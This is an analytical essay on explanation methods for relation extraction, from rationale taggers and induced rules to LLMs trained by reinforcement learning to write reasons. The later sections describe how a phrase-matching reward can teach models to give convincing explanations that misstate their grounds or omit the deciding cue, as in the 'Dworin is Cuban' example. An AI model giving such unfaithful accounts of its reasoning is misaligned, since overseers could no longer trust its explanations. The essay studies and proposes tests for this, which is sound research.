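The tagger's human evidence comes from hand-written rules, which match only 20.7% of the TACRED training examples that have a relation. In these examples, the words of the rule are labeled as important. All parts of the system train first on these examples alone and then on the full training set, where the system predicts which words to mark in the remaining examples without such labels.

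One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a person being born in a city. The tagger gives "born" a score of 0.86, "in" a score of 0.25 and every other word less than 0.2. The system treats words that score above 0.8 as important and words that score below 0.2 as unimportant, so only "in" is undecided. It tries the relation classifier both with and without that word. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 with "born" and 0.5 with "born in", then "born" alone becomes the target for the tagger.

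The tagger starts with what it learned from the rules about which words are important. In most examples, it then learns to mark the words that best lead the classifier to the correct label. Because the search for these words uses the correct label even when the classifier would have chosen another, the tagger learns which words should support the correct answer, and these may not be the words behind the classifier's actual answer.

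Restricting the relation classifier to the marked words did not lower F1 on TACRED or CoNLL04. On TACRED, the system scored 70.5%, against 70.1% for plain SpanBERT, a difference within the variation between training runs. On CoNLL04, whose sentences often contain several relations, it scored 79.5% against 75.8%.

Tang and Surdeanu scored the explanations in two ways. On test sentences that a rule matches, the words the tagger marked had an F1 of 95.8% against the rule's words. As they point out, this mainly confirms that the tagger had learned to imitate the rules. For the harder test, they themselves marked the smallest set of words that explains the relation in each of 100 TACRED sentences that no rule matches.

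| Explanation | F1 against people, TACRED | F1 against people, CoNLL04 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tagger | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CXPlain (masks one word at a time) | 36.5% | 27.8% |
| Attention weights | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| LIME | 18.1% | 30.1% |
| Shapley values | 16.8% | 23.3% |

The tagger generalises beyond the rules, but the table compares methods with different aims. The tagger has learned to predict what people mark, whereas Shapley values are meant to describe what the classifier used. The figures therefore measure plausibility, not faithfulness to the model.

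### Why the tagged words may not have decided the label

Tang and Surdeanu did not test model-faithfulness. They call their method "faithful by design" because the relation classifier uses only the tagged tokens. However, the classifier receives these tokens as vectors that SpanBERT has computed from the whole sentence, so a word that the tagger left out can still affect the label through the vectors of the tagged words and the arguments.

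One of the paper's own errors suggests that the system can rely on words its tagger did not mark. Given a sentence saying that Benjamin Chertoff was not a close relative of Michael Chertoff, the system wrongly predicted a family relation of the "other" kind. The tagger had marked only the arguments, and the placeholders hid the shared surname. Knowing that both arguments are people gives little reason to choose "other family", since they could also be spouses, siblings, or parent and child. The prediction most likely came from the unmarked word "relative".

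A comparison system used the same encoder and relation classifier, but its tagger learned without rules, by a method Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed in 2016. The tagger marked so many irrelevant words that its agreement with people was only 8.3%, yet the system still scored 69.1% F1 on TACRED. Training for good classification evidently does little to make the tagger mark the right words.

The decision whether any relation exists is even less restricted, because it depends on the vector of a special token at the start of the input, which draws on the whole sentence. This decision is the one that matters for (John, 1561) in the sentence about Ed, and the tagged words play no part in it.

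A second encoder that read only the marked words would keep the unmarked words from affecting the label through the vectors. The 2016 method originally worked this way, but Tang and Surdeanu found that a shared encoder performed better. Even with separate encoders, the tagger reads the full sentence and could signal the label through the words it marks, for example by marking a comma for one relation and "the" for another. To measure how much the unmarked words affect the label in practice, one could replace them before the encoder reads them and count how often the label changes.

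### Rules that make the decision themselves

The 2023 system can also turn its marks into rules that a program can run. In "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", the tagger marks "daughter" and the classifier predicts that Emma is John's child. The system then finds the shortest grammatical paths from "daughter" to "John" and to "Emma". The resulting rule assigns this relation whenever the same word connects two people by the same paths.

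In these systems, the explanation is the rule that makes the decision. A rule containing "daughter" matches only if that word is in the sentence, and no hidden vector can supply the label instead. The rules also include grammatical paths, which a list of marked words lacks. A rule learned from "Ed was born in 1561" would require the person to be the grammatical subject of "born". In the sentence about Ed and John, "John" depends on "son", so the rule would not assign John the birth year as long as the parser analyses the sentence correctly.

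The price is accuracy.

| System | F1, TACRED | F1, CoNLL04 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Rules from training sentences | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| Rules from test sentences | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Hand-written rules and rules from test sentences | 68.3% | 63.8% |
| Neural classifier | 70.5% | 79.5% |

Many of the rules that score 68.3% on TACRED, close to the neural classifier's score, come from that classifier's own predictions on the same test sentences. Anyone using the rules on new text without the network would have only the hand-written rules and those from the training sentences. Together, these two sets reach 50.8% on CoNLL04. For TACRED the paper gives 58.2%, with a recall of 63.0%. That cannot be right for a simple combination, because the two sets' separate recalls are only 24.2% and 30.3%. The figures seem to have been swapped with those in another row of the table,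 in which case the F1 is 47.4%.

The rules explain the rule system perfectly but only approximate the network. Where the two disagree, a rule doesn't show why the network chose its label. The rules' practical advantage is that an expert can correct a bad one without disturbing the others. Tang and Surdeanu attribute much of the loss to exact matching, since a rule for "daughter" doesn't apply to a sentence with "son".

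### Language models that write out their reasons

Large language models can write their reasons in sentences before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the written reasons can influence the answer in a way that the 2021 decoder's rules could not. What the model has learned determines whether the reasons do influence the answer and whether they include the factors that mattered.

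Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *R1-RE*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model the definitions that human annotators use and trained it to reason about them before choosing a relation. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response in the correct format receives 1 point, plus 2 for the right label or minus 1.5 for a wrong one, and the content of the reasoning does not affect the score.

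The training improved accuracy on unfamiliar text. After training on a public corpus of general relations, the model correctly classified 65.8% of examples from a private corpus on mental illness, compared with 35.2% before training and 49.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on labels. Its responses grew from about 200 tokens to between 500 and 1,000.

Dai and colleagues describe the result as "genuinely human-like annotation behavior", because the model compares each candidate relation with its definition before it decides. They base this on reading the model's responses. The reward depends on whether the label is right, whatever the reasoning says, so training encourages the model neither to make its reasoning look convincing nor to report its real grounds.

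### Paying for the right phrases

In *The Answer Lies Within*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) reward the explanation as well. Their system, CogRE, is not given the names of the relations. It gets one sentence that illustrates a relation and a second sentence to test, each with two marked arguments, and must predict whether the two sentences express the same relation.

Language models often fail here by matching words. In one example, the first sentence says that Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki, and the second says that Arcandor was known as Karstadt in 2000. A model answered that both give an alternative name, but the correct label for the second is "no relation" because its marked arguments are not the two company names. This error follows the event heuristic, with "known as" as the cue instead of "born".

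CogRE's prompt divides the work into three steps. The model summarises how the two arguments are related in each sentence, picks out the phrases that express the relation, and then reasons from these to a yes or no. The summaries are meant to keep it from matching stray words. (One of the four worked examples in the prompt gets the direction wrong. Its sentence makes Tesla a subsidiary of Panasonic, and its summary makes Panasonic a subsidiary of Tesla.)

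On NYT29, a corpus of newspaper text, Qwen2.5-14B scored 24.65% F1 with the steps, 21.3% when it answered directly and 17.6% when it reasoned freely. Leaving out the summaries lowered Phi-4's F1 on TACRED from 31.1% to 12.6%.

The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for phrases that indicate the relation. To build a dictionary of such phrases, they collected up to five explanations per relation in which the untrained model had answered "yes" correctly. GPT-4o extracted the telling phrases, and the words of the relation's name went in as well. For sentences whose true relations are r₁ and r₂, the reward is

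$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\frac{S(r_1)+S(r_2)}{2}, \qquad S(r) = \frac{0.4\,E_r + P_r}{L/5}$$

R_answer is 3 for a correct "yes", 1 for a correct "no", −3 for a wrong "yes" and −1 for a wrong "no". P_r is the number of the dictionary's relation phrases for r that occur in the explanation, E_r is the same count for phrases about the entities, and L is the explanation's length in words. The indicator 𝟙 makes the second term zero if the answer is wrong.

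Suppose both sentences are about founders, the model correctly answers "yes", and its explanation contains two relation phrases and one entity phrase. These phrases add 2.4/10 = 0.24 points to the 3 for the answer if the explanation is 50 words long, and 0.48 if it is 25 words long.

These amounts are small, but they matter because the training method compares several responses to the same pair of sentences and favours those that score above the group's average. If all the responses in a group are correct, they have the same R_answer, so only the phrases and the length determine which ones the training reinforces.

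### The case for the reward

The table shows the F1 scores before training, after training on correct answers alone, and after training with the phrase reward added.

| Model and corpus | Untrained | Answers only | Answers and phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TACRED | 31.1% | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Phi-4, NYT29 | 17.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TACRED | 28.8% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NYT29 | 24.7% | 27.7% | 48.1% |

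The largest gain, in the last row, is 23.46 points over the untrained model and about 20 points over training on answers alone. In the other three rows, the phrases added between 0.4 and 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B had barely changed during its answers-only training on NYT29, so the 20-point gap may be large because the phrase reward got a stalled training run moving, rather than because the model learned that much from the phrases. The TACRED differences also rest on few cases, since only 82 of the 15,000 test pairs share a relation.

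Guo and colleagues have good evidence that the models did not merely memorise the dictionary. The relations in the test sets are different from those in training, so repeating phrases from the lists cannot account for the model's score. Phi-4, trained on NYT29, also improved on relations from Wikidata, from 19.6% with the answers-only reward to 31.8% with both rewards. The gain came from fewer false matches, as the model found 14 of the 51 true pairs, down from 16 with the answers-only reward.

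People also rated each explanation out of three points. An explanation earned one point for each of the two sentences it summarised correctly and concisely, and one for a sound judgement, consistent with the corpus labels, of whether the relations match. For each model and corpus, the researchers sampled 40 explanations, ten from each combination of true and predicted answer, so better accuracy alone could not raise the total.

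| Model and corpus | Untrained | Answers only | Answers and phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TACRED | 89 | 93 | 111 |
| Phi-4, NYT29 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TACRED | 85 | 87 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NYT29 | 59 | 58 | 91 |

The maximum total is 120. The phrase reward gave the best total every time, and the rise from 59 to 91 is the 54% improvement the paper highlights. Some of the explanations clearly improved. For example, given a sentence about a lawsuit against Angelo Mozilo, co-founder of Countrywide Financial, Phi-4 summarised the lawsuit before training. After training, it wrote that Mozilo is a co-founder of the company, which is the relation in question.

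### What the reward leaves out

The reward checks that a phrase occurs in the explanation of a correct answer, but not that the phrase appears in the input sentence, concerns the two arguments, or affected the answer. It therefore trains the model to give plausible explanations. A model could learn to write "founder" in its explanation while basing its answer on the types of the arguments.

Some of the phrases do not express the relation. The dictionary for nationality consists of "president", "minister", "prime" and "chancellor". For the place where a company was founded it includes "logo", and for where an ethnic group lives it includes "gas", "loan" and "pipelines". These words probably come from the few sentences that the untrained model got right. A president usually has the nationality of the country they lead, but the title doesn't state it, so here the reward trains the model to cite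 a spurious cue.

In one example from the paper, training had a worse effect, making the explanation more convincing but less true to the text. The sentence says that Dworin recalls with pride that the Cuban leader did not ignore the Jews, and the corpus gives Dworin's origin as Cuban. Before training, Phi-4 accurately summarised the sentence as Dworin recalling the Cuban leader's acknowledgement of the Jews. After training with the phrase reward, it wrote "Dworin is Cuban". Guo and colleagues present this as an improvement because it agrees with the label. But "Cuban" describes the leader, and the sentence does not give Dworin's origin.

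For the fully trained Phi-4 on TACRED, explanations of wrong "yes" answers received a rating of 29 out of 30, the same as explanations of correct ones. Only 27% of the relations it predicted on this test were correct. A curator who accepted predictions because the explanations read well would let most of the errors through. Some of these errors may be mistakes in TACRED's labels, but probably not most.

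### An experiment that would settle it

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate what happens inside the models. Neither their paper nor the one on R1-RE reports a test of whether the written reasons match the models' computation. Such a test would be useful, given the misleading explanations that Matton and colleagues describe.

The three versions of CogRE are a good starting point because they differ mainly in the reward. One would collect sentences for which all three correctly answer "yes", note the phrase each explanation cites, edit the sentences in the same ways as Ed's, and run the models again. Replacing the cited phrase, or attaching it to someone else, should change the answer to "no", while substituting new names of the same types should not change it.

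If the version trained on phrases passes these tests more often than the version trained on answers alone, the reward has improved the decision as well as the explanation. If only its ratings are higher, it has mainly learned which phrases to cite.

One can also edit the explanation by stopping the model after its summaries, changing "founder" to "critic" in one of them, and letting it continue. If the model still answers "yes", the summary was not guiding the answer. If it switches to "no", the summary affects the answer, but the test does not show why the model wrote that summary. The model may well have answered "yes" for Dworin because it had just written that he was Cuban. But it could have written that only because a person and a nationality occur in the same sentence, so the edits to the sentence are also necessary.

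Researchers could test whether the phrase reward discourages honesty by planting an invented word that predicts "yes" and counting how often models that rely on it mention it in their explanations. The reward gives no credit for mentioning the word and falls slightly with each extra word in the explanation, so it may teach a model to leave out the cue that decided its answer.
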